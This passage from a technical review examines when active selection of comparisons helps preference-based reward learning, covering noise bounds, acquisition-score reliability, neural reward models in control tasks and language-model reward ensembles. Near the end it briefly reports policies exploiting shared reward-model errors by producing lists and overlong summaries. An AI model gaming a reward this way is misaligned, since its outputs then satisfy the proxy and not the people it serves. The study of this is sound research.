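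Errors spread evenly over all comparisons limit the gain much less. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak consider finding the point on a line where the right answer changes from no to yes by asking a person about individual points. If the person is right with probability at least 1/2 + c at every point, however close to the change, an adapted form of halving reduces the error exponentially with the number of labels n, while random selection reduces it only in proportion to 1/n. If the answers become random near the change, the error no longer falls exponentially. A person who occasionally presses the wrong button therefore limits active selection less than one who is careful but can't decide between similar items.

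Mussmann and Liang also relate the gain to the error rate of the final classifier. Under their assumptions, including a symmetric pool and well-calibrated probabilities, the gain lies between 1/(4e) and 1/(2e), where e is the share of answers that the best linear model gets wrong. At an error rate of 30%, the gain is therefore at most 1.7. They tested the relationship on 21 public datasets, starting with 100 random labels and continuing to 1,000. The gain correlated with 1/e (0.79), and wherever the error was below 10%, the gain was at least 3. In a synthetic problem with two overlapping clusters, the gain stayed below 1.1. When the clusters were further apart, active selection needed about 200 labels where random selection needed 1,000.

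In Geifman and El-Yaniv's results on image classification with deep networks, the gain was 6 on handwritten digits (1% error), 2 on a harder set (10% error), and 1 on a third set (35% error). The gain falls as error rises, as the theory predicts, but 6 is far below the 25 to 50 that the formula would give for a 1% error. These results support the formula only loosely, because it describes two classes and a linear model with many labels. They do suggest that noise also limits the gain for nonlinear models.

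### An unreliable score

So far the selector has known which labels are informative. In practice it has to rely on an acquisition function that may be wrong. Its effect can be approximated with three quantities:

- c is the relative spread of informativeness in the pool, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean.
- r is the correlation between the score and the true informativeness.
- m is the expected maximum of M independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where M is the number of candidates for each label. It is 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000.

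Set the average informativeness to 1, and suppose that the score and the informativeness are jointly normal. The candidate with the highest score lies m standard deviations above the average score. Its informativeness lies only r · m standard deviations above average, because the rest of the high score comes from error. One such standard deviation equals c, so the chosen label is worth

1 + r c m

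average labels. If the labels don't repeat one another, this is also roughly the gain. The table applies the formula to a good and a bad value of r and c.

| Correlation r | Spread c | Gain with 100 candidates | Gain with 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

In the last row, active selection saves about 5% of the labels with 100 candidates, which would be hard to detect in an experiment with only a few repetitions. Scoring a hundred times as many candidates barely helps, because m grows slowly with the number of candidates. Improving r from 0.1 to 0.8 helps much more when c is large. Better uncertainty estimates therefore can't help much when the candidates are about equally informative.

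The correlation can also be negative, for example if a score that favours ambiguous comparisons selects those on which people disagree for reasons unrelated to the reward. With r at −0.2, c at 0.5 and 100 candidates, a chosen label is worth 0.75 average ones, so active selection needs a third more labels than random selection. A larger pool makes this worse because the selector can find more extreme examples of unhelpful comparisons.

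The formula is approximate because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no maximum, while informativeness often does. In the noise example with s at 1, the relative spread of p(1 − p) is about 0.22. With a perfect score and 100 candidates, the formula gives a gain of 1.56, but the true limit is 1.21. When informativeness is concentrated in a few rare pairs, as in the lopsided pool, the formula can underestimate the gain.

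### Does dimension remove the gain?

When answers contain no errors, a higher dimension does not reduce the relative saving from choosing queries. The thousands of dimensions in language-model embeddings, compared with four or five features for a robot, therefore do not explain the smaller gthe gain by themselves in that case. *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning* (Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni, 2009) studies linear separators, which assign a point to one of two classes according to which side of a flat surface it lies on. For a comparison, the point is the feature difference and the classes are the two possible answers. In the paper's setting, the points are spread evenly over a sphere and the surface passes through its centre, as it always does for comparisons.

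To misclassify at most a share ε of the points, random selection needs on the order of d/ε labels, where d is the number of features, and the active method needs on the order of d · log(1/ε). Since d multiplies both numbers, it cancels in the ratio. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, random selection needs about 22 times as many labels as the active method for an error of 1% and about 145 times as many for 0.1%, whether there are 5 features or 5,000.

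One active learning method keeps a single estimate v of the weights and queries a label only when |v · x| is below a threshold, meaning that the point x lies close to the estimated surface. If the label contradicts the estimate, the method replaces v with v − 2(v · x)x, so points very close to the surface cause only small changes. When too few labels contradict the estimate, it halves the threshold. The size of the update is essential because the standard perceptron, which adds or subtracts the whole point after each mistake, overshoots near the surface and needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to reach error ε, however it chooses them. Active selection can therefore fail because of the training rule even when it picks the right comparisons.

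The result also depends on how the points in the pool are distributed. Dasgupta and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, if the distribution is arbitrary, no active method can guarantee using fewer than 1/ε labels, even for surfaces through the centre. They also cite a lower bound for noisy problems, on the order of η²/ε² labels, where η is the error rate of the best separator and ε is the allowed excess over it. This bound grows with the square of 1/ε instead of its logarithm, so halving ε quadruples it.

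More features can even increase the gain when some comparisons are much harder than others. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim only to predict the preferred item in every pair. In their example there are d pairs, each differing in one feature. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A few answers settle each of the first d − 1 pairs, but the last requires about 1/ε² answers. A rule based on G-optimal design keeps reducing the uncertainty on all of the pairs, including those whose order is already clear, and needs about d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun instead choose the pair with the largest value of

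width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward difference|

where the width is measured from the centre of the interval to its edge. The value is positive only if the interval still includes zero, so the rule stops asking about settled pairs and needs about d + 1/ε² labels. With ε at 0.1, this is 110 labels instead of 1,000 for 10 features, and 200 instead of 10,000 for 100 features. Random selection would spread its labels as evenly as the G-optimal rule does, so the gain over it should be similar. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, and the example is extreme because no answer about one pair gives any information about another.

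Castro and Nowak's results seem to point the other way. They allow the boundary between the two answers to be any sufficiently smooth surface instead of a flat one. Let α be its smoothness and let ρ = (d − 1)/α measure its complexity. The parameter κ describes how quickly answers become reliable away from the boundary. A value of 1 means that they are reliable right up to it, and a value of 2 means that p moves away from 1/2 in proportion to the distance, as in the Bradley-Terry model. With n labels, the lowest excess error that each method can guarantee over all such problems, apart from constants and logarithms, is

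active: n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 2))
random: n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 1))

The exponents become nearly equal as d grows, because a difference of 1 in the denominator matters less and less. But solving both formulas for n gives the number of labels needed for a target error ε, and the ratio of these numbers is

gain = (1/ε)^(1/κ)

It no longer includes the dimension. The table shows the result for an error of 0.1, with κ = 2, α = 1 and all constants set to 1.

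| Dimensions | Active exponent | Random exponent | Active labels | Random labels | Error of random selection with the active method's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 32 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.167 | 0.154 | 1 million | 3.2 million | 0.12 |
| 101 | 0.0196 | 0.0194 | 10⁵¹ | 3.2 × 10⁵¹ | 0.10 |

The gain is a factor of 3.2 in every row, but the difference in error at the same number of labels shrinks because tripling the data hardly reduces the error in high dimensions. In the last two rows, the two methods would have almost identical curves on a plot of error against labels, although one still needs three times as many labels as the other to reach the same error. Comparing errors at a fixed number of labels can therefore miss a gain that comparing label counts would reveal.

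In these formulas the gain also keeps growing as ε shrinks, whereas the noise calculation put a fixed limit on it. The results differ because they make different assumptions about the reward, and strong assumptions help random selection as well as active selection. If the boundary can have any smooth shape, a label far from it gives little information about its exact position, so random selection wastes most of its labels. A linear reward model with the correct logistic formula can learn from distant labels too, because they depend on the same weights. Its excess error falls in proportion to 1/n even with random labels, so choosing queries can improve only the constant.

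A high value of κ removes the gain completely, because answers are then close to random over a wide region around the boundary. Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2021) show in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* that exact ties can have a similar effect for another flexible class of problems. They identify two ways an active method can save labels. It can cover the boundary evenly where a random sample might miss parts of it, but this saving disappears when the pool is already close to uniform. It can also stop querying regions where more labels would not improve the classifier, but this saving is limited if the problem may contain regions where both answers are equally good. The method should stop querying those regions too, but it can't distinguish an exact tie from a slight preference without collecting many labels.

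Kpotufe and colleagues prove that in this situation no active method can guarantee a better rate than random selection, though active selection may still save a constant share of the labels. If the pool is uneven, active selection can again improve on the worst-case rate of random selection. It is easy to imagine pairs of equally good summaries, but the theorem covers flexible functions, and Kpotufe and colleagues leave open whether the same distinction matters for simpler models.

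The known result is more favourable for simpler models. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang prove that, for classes of classifiers with a finite VC dimension and under a standard noise condition, active selection always needs fewer labels than random selection once the target accuracy is high enough. VC dimension measures the complexity of a class by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. When noise is high, however, all problems with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels in the worst case, so a favourable arrangement of the data, which can make a noiseless problem very easy for an active method, no longer helps much.

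Dimension alone therefore cannot explain why active selection saves so little with language models. It could contribute indirectly, because when there are fewer labels than dimensions, the weights are estimated poorly and the scores calculated from them are unreliable. Noise is a more direct explanation. With 73% agreement and an otherwise even pool, the gain would stay below a factor of 2 even if the selector knew the true weights, and unreliable scores could easily reduce it to nearly 1.

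## Neural reward models in simulated control

Simulated control lies between the robot experiments and language models. The reward model is a neural network that takes joint angles, velocities or screen images as input instead of hand-designed features, but it doesn't process text and usually isn't pretrained. A program labels most of the comparisons using the true reward. The benefit of active selection already varies by method and task in this setting, so the properties of language can't fully explain the small gains with language models.

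The network assigns a reward to each state, and the reward of a segment (a short clip of a trajectory) is the sum of its states' rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of each answer, as it did for the robots.

### Stand-ins for the posterior

These networks are small by current standards. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units and 17 inputs, the number used to describe a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, has 5,377 weights. The robot posterior had a single peak because the reward was linear in the weights, but a network's output is nonlinear in its weights, so its posterior can have many peaks. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions, so every peak has a huge number of copies. These copies are harmless, but other peaks may fit the labels equally well and make different predictions about new pairs,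 so a correct average over the posterior has to include them.

*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes exact inference as analytically intractable because of this nonlinearity. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses gradients to take long steps, would sample from the true posterior if it could run indefinitely. For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), researchers ran it on modern networks by spreading the work over hundreds of TPUs, Google's specialised chips. Active selection needs a new posterior after every label or batch, so it has to use something cheaper. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five approximations:

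- An ensemble uses its members as samples from the posterior. Zhou and Biyik trained five networks, which differed in their initial weights and in the order of their training data.
- Dropout trains one network while randomly switching off a share of its weights, here 30%. It continues to do so during prediction, and each random pattern counts as a sample. The designer fixes this share, so the spread need not shrink as labels accumulate.
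- Laplace approximation finds the best-fitting weights and measures how steeply the posterior falls around them. It then replaces the posterior with a normal distribution of matching width, which covers only one peak.
- Last-layer sampling trains the whole network, then runs Markov chain Monte Carlo on the final layer alone. The reward is linear in these weights, so the problem resembles the robot case with 64 learned features. The method ignores uncertainty about the features themselves.
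- Subspace inference restricts the weights to a few hundred directions and maintains a posterior over positions along them. Zhou and Biyik proposed a version of this method that updates the posterior with a Kalman filter.

### Mixed results with ensembles

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. To test this rule, they replaced it with random selection and had a program label the pairs. They gave each simulated robot task 700 labels and averaged five runs, and gave each Atari game about 5,500 labels and averaged three. The effect varied by task, and choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some. Christiano and colleagues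 called their rule a crude approximation and suggested estimating the value of each label instead.

Three models also give a very coarse disagreement score if each votes for one clip. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, define disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that vote for the first clip. With three models, the score is 0 when they all agree and 2/9 when they don't, so it cannot rank the pairs on which they disagree.

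Christiano and colleagues found a clearer effect from when labels were collected. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. Choosing among clips can't make up for behaviour that none of them show. They also estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and 5,000 labels about $36 at the US minimum wage, so a more expensive selection method could easily cost as much as it saved.

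*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up, returned to random selection because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had not improved results and had slowed updates to the reward model.

Later experiments were more favourable to active selection. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and compared selection rules over ten runs. Ensemble disagreement and the uncertainty of a single model's prediction both beat random selection, while a rule that spread the comparisons evenly over the pool did not. The two successful rules also chose more pairs that the simulated teacher considered equally good. In that test the teacher marked such pairs as ties instead of guessing, which gave the reward model much more information than a forced choice, because a tie means the difference is close to zero. In *LEMUR*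 (2026), selecting the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave a modest improvement, but random selection recovered most of the achievable return. The amount of behaviour shown in each comparison mattered more than which segments the algorithm chose.

Shin and colleagues compared ensembles against dropout on 16 tasks, using a program that gave error-free preference labels and repeating the runs with three random seeds. They used each reward model and a fixed dataset to train a policy, the rule that controls the agent, and judged the reward model by how well the policy performed. With ensembles, choosing queries by disagreement beat random selection on 14 tasks, and choosing them by information gain beat it on 10. With dropout, disagreement beat random selection on only 4 tasks and information gain on 6.

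But many of these tasks are poor tests of a reward model. On one HalfCheetah dataset, a policy trained with the true reward scored 4,096, and one trained with a constant reward scored 3,984. On a similar dataset for a one-legged hopper, the constant reward did slightly better than the true one. Shin and colleagues therefore focused on five tasks in which uninformative rewards clearly hurt performance. In their results, ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five, although they write that it did so on all five. On the fifth, which involves merging traffic, random selection scored 110 and disagreement 89, where 100 is the score with the true reward.

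### A Kalman filter in 200 dimensions

The method of Zhou and Biyik replaces the thousands of network weights θ with a vector z of 200 numbers:

θ = θ* + Dz

To find the directions in D, they train the network by gradient descent on eight labels for 420 steps. They discard the first 20 sets of weights and then keep every second one, which leaves 200 snapshots. Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the snapshots vary most, and the last snapshot becomes θ*. A covariance matrix for all the weights of the HalfCheetah network would have 29 million entries, while one for z has 40,000.

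The posterior over z is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. When a label arrives, the extended Kalman filter approximates the Bradley-Terry probability by a straight line around μ. Let p be the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. Let g be the gradient, with respect to z, of the reward difference between the two segments. Leaving out a constant scale factor and writing the update for a single outcome, the filter computes

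h = p(1 − p)g

s = hᵀΣh + v

k = Σh / s

and then replaces μ with μ + k(y − p) and Σ with Σ − s k kᵀ. The gradient g has the role that the feature difference had for a linear reward, but it changes as the network learns. The mean moves furthest when the answer is surprising and the posterior is wide in the direction of h. Each update uses only the newest label, whereas the other four methods retrain on all the labels.

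Zhou and Biyik set the constant v, the assumed noise in an answer, to 0.07. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with a probability of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, so the filter treats the closest comparisons as more than three times as reliable as that model implies. The filter also adds a little variance before each label to keep the posterior from becoming too narrow. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings, which they tuned by trying a range of values. Someone with only 60 labels would have few available for this tuning.

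To choose a comparison, the algorithm draws 100 vectors z from the posterior and converts each into a full network. It then scores each pair with the information-gain formula from the robot experiments.

### How much selection helped each method

Zhou and Biyik tested all five approximations on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories for simulated control. The tasks included running and hopping robots, a hand that twirls a pen, and a ball in a maze. Each method received the eight initial labels and then 60 more from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program labeled the pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model and chose the worse segment about 5 to 15% of the time. The researchers repeated each experiment with 12 random seeds and measured the log-likelihood of answers to 3,000 held-out comparisons. Log-likelihood here is the average logarithm of the probability that the reward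 model gave to the actual answer. Values closer to zero are better, and always predicting 50% gives −0.69.

Information gain was the only acquisition function that did at least as well as random selection with all five methods. The appendix reports tests of the differences in the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a method learns quickly and when its final model is good. The last two columns of the table give each method's score relative to the Kalman filter with active selection, calculated from the reported differences.

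| Method | Active minus random | p-value | Active score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | +0.01 | 0.077 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Last-layer sampling | +0.03 | below 0.001 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Ensemble | +0.12 | below 0.001 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Laplace | +0.04 | 0.011 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.25 | −0.23 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the methods. Zhou and Biyik conclude that active selection performed about as well as random selection for the Kalman filter, and they found no benefit for dropout. The ensemble improved most, but it still scored about 0.04 below the Kalman filter with random selection. Replacing the approximation could therefore improve results more than actively choosing the comparisons. These differences in area do not measure how many labels each method saved.

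The ensemble improved so much partly because it did poorly with random labels. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the methods trained mainly by gradient descent overfit the eight initial labels. In their account, the Kalman filter uses those labels to find its directions and then starts from a broad distribution. Selection may have helped the ensemble partly by correcting this early overfitting.

In a separate test with three seeds and five sampled models per method, dropout's final log-likelihood was −0.77, worse than always predicting 50%. The ensemble reached −0.52 and the Kalman filter −0.22. Increasing the ensemble to 100 networks raised its log-likelihood to −0.31, so five networks were probably too few to represent the posterior well. Sample count alone doesn't explain the Kalman filter's advantage, since it also did best across the 12 tasks when every method used five models.

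Neither the Kalman filter nor last-layer sampling beat random selection when they used disagreement or prediction entropy instead of information gain. Disagreement did particularly badly with the Kalman filter on two tasks, one with human pen-twirling data and one with a large maze. This may be because Zhou and Biyik convert each sampled model's prediction into a vote for one segment before taking the variance of the votes. If half of the models give the first segment a probability of 0.51 and the other half 0.49, the votes split evenly and disagreement is at its maximum, even though every prediction is close to chance and the information gain is only about 0.0003 bits.

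Shin and colleagues also measured disagreement by counting votes, but their simulated teacher always labeled the segment with the higher return as preferred, so a comparison could provide a full bit of information even when the two returns were nearly equal. This may explain why disagreement worked better in their experiments, although the two studies also used different networks and measures of success. An acquisition function that works with a perfect simulated teacher may fail when the answers are noisy.

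Better calibration did not guarantee a larger benefit from selection either. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out as predicted. On one walking task with three seeds, the Kalman filter had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities), behind the ensemble with active selection. But across the 12 tasks, selection significantly improved the ensemble and not the Kalman filter. Calibration measures whether the average prediction is right, while information gain also depends on how the individual predictions vary around that average. A model whose individual predictions are all 0.7 can be just as well calibrated as one whose predictions are split evenly between 0.5 and 0.9.

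### Policies, human answers and images

Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the recorded data with the different reward models, using five seeds. These policies earned similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained with the true reward. As Shin and colleagues had found, a policy trained on good recorded behaviour may perform well with almost any reward. Policies that Zhou and Biyik trained with a reward of zero everywhere did worse than those trained with the true reward in most tasks, so the reward did matter, but even the weaker reward models seem to have captured enough of it. A reward model can therefore get better at predicting comparisons with little effect on the trained policy's behaviour.

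The results were weaker when Zhou and Biyik repeated the reward-learning experiment with crowd-sourced human answers and five seeds. None of the methods predicted the answers well, and active selection did not beat random selection with any of them. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which the methods could not represent because they were designed to learn one person's reward.

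In one test, on tasks with camera images, Zhou and Biyik did use a pretrained image network, ResNet18, which had been trained on the ImageNet photo collection. It converts each image into an embedding of 512 numbers, from which a smaller network computes the reward. They fine-tuned the whole model on 150 labels, then froze the image network and ran the Kalman filter on the smaller one in a 500-dimensional subspace. Over three tasks and five seeds, the filter did about as well as an ensemble, and dropout did worse. The benefit of active selection varied by task, but overall the filter showed a promising improvement over random selection.

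Pretrained embeddings therefore don't necessarily remove the benefit of choosing which comparisons to label. The experiment can't isolate the embeddings' effect, though, because it didn't test the reward model without them. The model was also larger than in the other tasks and had already learned from 150 labels before selection began.

Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their approach will work for reward models as large as foundation models, which are large pretrained networks such as language models. Memory alone would be an obstacle. The matrix D has about a million entries for the HalfCheetah network, but 200 directions would require 1.3 trillion entries for the larger summary model of Stiennon and colleagues, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Restricting the filter to a small part of the network would avoid this problem, but the posterior would then leave out uncertainty about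 everything the rest of the network computes.

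## Uncertainty estimates in reward models fine-tuned from one language model

In the simulated-control experiments, each ensemble member was a small network with its own random initial weights. Pretraining a separate language model for each member is too expensive, so researchers usually start all members from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving built such an ensemble to choose comparisons between summaries. They knew of no earlier attempt to choose human labels actively while fine-tuning a language model. Their result is the main evidence that unreliable uncertainty estimates reduce the gain from active learning.

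### How the members come to share errors

Gleave and Irving make each ensemble member by copying the pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a randomly initialized layer that outputs a reward. They then train the whole network on the comparisons. For each member, they count each comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability, so each member trains on a different random subset of about half the labels.

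Everything else is the same at the start. If pretraining has produced no feature that separates sarcastic praise from sincere praise, for example, every member will probably misread sarcastic summaries in the same way. Let the reward that member k gives to a text x be

r_k(x) = r(x) + b(x) + e_k(x)

where r is the true reward, b is an error common to all members, and e_k is the member's own error. The spread between members depends only on e_k. Averaging many members also cancels most of e_k, so the spread measures the part of the error that the average has mostly removed, and gives no direct information about b, the part that remains. Disagreement can still be useful if both errors tend to be large on the same texts.

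### No detectable gain on Reddit summaries

Gleave and Irving used comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had already collected, so the algorithm only had to choose which existing labels to reveal. Their training set held 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and took the one with the highest score, until it had 4,096 labels. The reward models had 417 million parameters.

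Over five random seeds, none of the three active selection rules (uncertainty sampling, Thompson sampling and ensemble variance) significantly beat random selection on held-out Reddit comparisons. Ensemble variance here means the variance of the members' predicted probabilities that the first summary wins. The result was the same in a shorter run with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles.

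This rules out a large gain more firmly than a small one. The same 417-million-parameter model, trained on the full training set, agreed with people on 61.8% of the Reddit test comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points over five seeds. The full set is about 23 times as large as 4,096 labels, or four and a half doublings. Even if accuracy had been only 50% at 4,096 labels, each doubling would have added 2.6 points on average, and 30% more labels would have added about one point. If the active-learning curves were about as noisy as the full-data results, a gain equivalent to 30% more labels would have been undetectable, while a gain equivalent to four times as many labels would probably have been visible.

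In addition, Thompson sampling is designed to find excellent summaries, but the test measured accuracy on ordinary pairs, many of which contain none.

As mentioned earlier, Gleave and Irving blame uneven aleatoric noise for the failure of uncertainty sampling. If p_k is the probability that member k gives to the first summary and p̄ is the average over members, the total variance of the predicted answer splits into two parts:

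p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of p_k

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble of two gives one pair the probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, and another pair 0.48 and 0.52. The total is 0.1875 for the first pair, of which 0.0225 is epistemic, and 0.25 for the second, of which 0.0004 is epistemic. Uncertainty sampling picks the second pair because its total is higher, although the members disagree far more about the first. Ranking by the total would match ranking by disagreement if the aleatoric part were the same for every pair.

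Uneven noise can't explain why ensemble variance also failed, because ensemble variance is supposed to exclude aleatoric uncertainty. Either disagreement among the ensemble members was a poor guide to what they had yet to learn, or there was little to gain from choosing which queries to label.

### A test against known probabilities

Human labels record which summary a person picked but not the probability behind the choice, so nobody can measure how wrong a prediction is on a single pair. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on the full human dataset and used it as an oracle in place of the human labelers, since its probabilities are known exactly. They sampled artificial labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the data with those labels.

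For each test pair, they compared the variance between ensemble members, their estimate of epistemic uncertainty, with the actual error. They measured error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities and the oracle's, which is zero when the two agree. The Spearman correlation, which compares how variance and error rank the pairs, was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variance in ranks. Larger models did slightly better, and resampling the data seemed to help a little, though not significantly.

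Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain why active selection failed. Their result is consistent with that, but a correlation of 0.36 makes the estimates look worse than they are, because even perfect estimates would not reach 1. An uncertainty estimate predicts the typical size of an error, but the actual error on a given pair also depends on chance, so a prediction with a large standard deviation can turn out almost exactly right.

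Even exact uncertainty estimates can correlate weakly with error when the pairs are about equally uncertain. Suppose each error is normally distributed around zero and the ensemble estimates its standard deviation exactly. By a rough calculation, if about two thirds of the pairs have standard deviations within a factor of 1.45 of the median, the rank correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error is only about 0.36. If that factor is 2, the correlation is about 0.56. The ensemble's estimates might therefore have been poor, or they might have been fairly good for pairs that were all about equally uncertain. Better estimates would help only in the first case.

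Gleave and Irving suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough, based on the improvement from 3 members to 42. Much of that improvement probably comes from measuring the spread among members more precisely. A standard deviation calculated from 3 members has a typical error of about 50%, compared with about 11% for 42. Adding more members would remove little further sampling noise, and members that start from the same pretrained model would not reveal the error they share.

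Even a correlation of 0.36 should help somewhat. If the score were equally correlated with a pair's informativeness, the earlier approximation 1 + r c m would give a gain of about 1.1 to 1.3 with 16 candidates and c between 0.2 and 0.5. The five-seed experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

Gleave and Irving raise several of these possibilities. The acquisition function might have been at fault, though they think this is unlikely because selecting by variance had worked in Christiano and colleagues' control tasks. The comparisons might have been similarly informative, in which case no selection rule could do much better than random. Judging summaries is also a narrow task compared with open-ended dialogue, so a random sample may cover most of what the model has to learn. The algorithm could choose only among existing pairs, and newly generated summaries might have made more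 informative ones. They suggest estimating an upper bound on the gain from any selection rule by greedily picking the labels that most improve accuracy on held-out data.

### Why good calibration didn't help

Gleave and Irving found that the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, and that calibration improved with larger models and more data. This is consistent with poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty, because calibration is averaged over many pairs, and errors on individual pairs can cancel.

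Suppose that all members give the first summary a probability of 0.7 in each of 1,000 pairs. The table shows two possible truths.

| True probability that people prefer the first summary | Expected choices of the first summary | Error on each pair | Disagreement between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 in every pair | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 in half of the pairs, 0.45 in the other half | 700 | 0.25 | 0 |

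The predictions are perfectly calibrated in both rows, but in the second row the ensemble has not learned what separates the two halves. More labels could correct this, so the uncertainty is epistemic. The estimated epistemic uncertainty is still zero, because the ensemble members all make the same predictions. A selector based on disagreement would therefore avoid these pairs, even though they should be labeled.

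A standard calibration test can't distinguish between these rows because it uses only p̄. Testing epistemic uncertainty requires the true probability for each pair, which the oracle provided. Collecting many human answers to the same pair would also work, but it would cost much more per pair.

### Ensembles with separate pretraining

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. In their view, fine-tuning needs fewer labels because each model stays close to its pretrained state, but this also keeps the members alike. They proposed pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one.

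Research on image classifiers supports the first part of this argument. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks from either one pretrained network or five separately pretrained ones. Networks with the same starting point ended up in one basin, a region of weight space where accuracy never drops much along a straight line between two networks. Ensembles of five did better with separate pretraining in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. Higher learning rates or longer training could push networks out of the basin, but the networks then lost the benefits of pretraining, and the ensemble got worse.

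Earlier work found much the same. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) reports that, when labels are scarce, varying the pretraining produces better ensembles than varying the fine-tuning. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports only a marginal improvement from combining several fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model older than those used as reward models. Adding strong noise to the weights makes the copies more diverse but less accurate.

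Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model with ones fine-tuned from different pretrained models in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out human comparisons of Reddit summaries, the standard deviation in accuracy across the 25 models was below one percentage point.

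The reward models agreed less about new text. In one test, a language model wrote two summaries of the same post, and each reward model picked the one it scored higher. The table shows how often two reward models picked different summaries, calculated from the reported agreement rates.

| Parameters | Same pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 9.6% | 18.9% |
| 770 million | 11.4% | 22.0% |
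| 3 billion | 14.1% | 21.9% |

Sharing pretraining removes about half of the disagreement between ensemble members at the two smaller model sizes and about a third at the largest. The members are therefore more similar, as conjectured, but still far from identical, and the effect of sharing may shrink with size.

The extra disagreement among separately pretrained models also reflects real errors. Eisenstein and colleagues had 3-billion-parameter reward models choose the best of 64 summaries and used a larger reward model to judge the results. A single reward model's choices beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90.0%. Averaging helps only to the extent that models make different mistakes, so the separately pretrained models must have shared fewer errors.

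When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to maximize the reward from an ensemble of reward models, every member of the ensemble favoured some of the same superficial features. About half of a dialogue model's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data. Summaries grew to about twice their original length. The reward models had all learned from the same comparisons, and they extrapolated in the same wrong direction outside the range of those comparisons. Selecting examples by ensemble disagreement would therefore have passed over these outputs, even though a few human labels on overlong summaries might have corrected the error.

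Eisenstein and colleagues used their ensembles to improve the reward, not to choose which examples to label. Their results confirm that shared pretraining makes ensemble members more alike, but don't show that this similarity is why active selection failed on summaries. They released all 15 pretrained models, so other researchers could test this by repeating Gleave and Irving's experiment twice, once with ensemble members that share a pretrained model and once with members that don't.

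### Repeated prompts

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain on the same Reddit data without separate pretraining. The paper attributes the earlier failures partly to redundancy. The pool contains about 14,000 different posts, and each appears in six or seven comparisons on average. If the reward model's predictions are uncertain for summaries of one post, all the comparisons for that post tend to score highly. An algorithm that scores each comparison separately can then fill a batch with near-duplicates, as happened with the robots.

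In the experiments, the algorithm requested 320 labels per batch. When it ranked comparisons by information gain alone, only about 70% of the posts in a batch were unique, and the first batch sometimes included more than ten comparisons for one post.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety. It selects the comparison with the largest value of

U + βH

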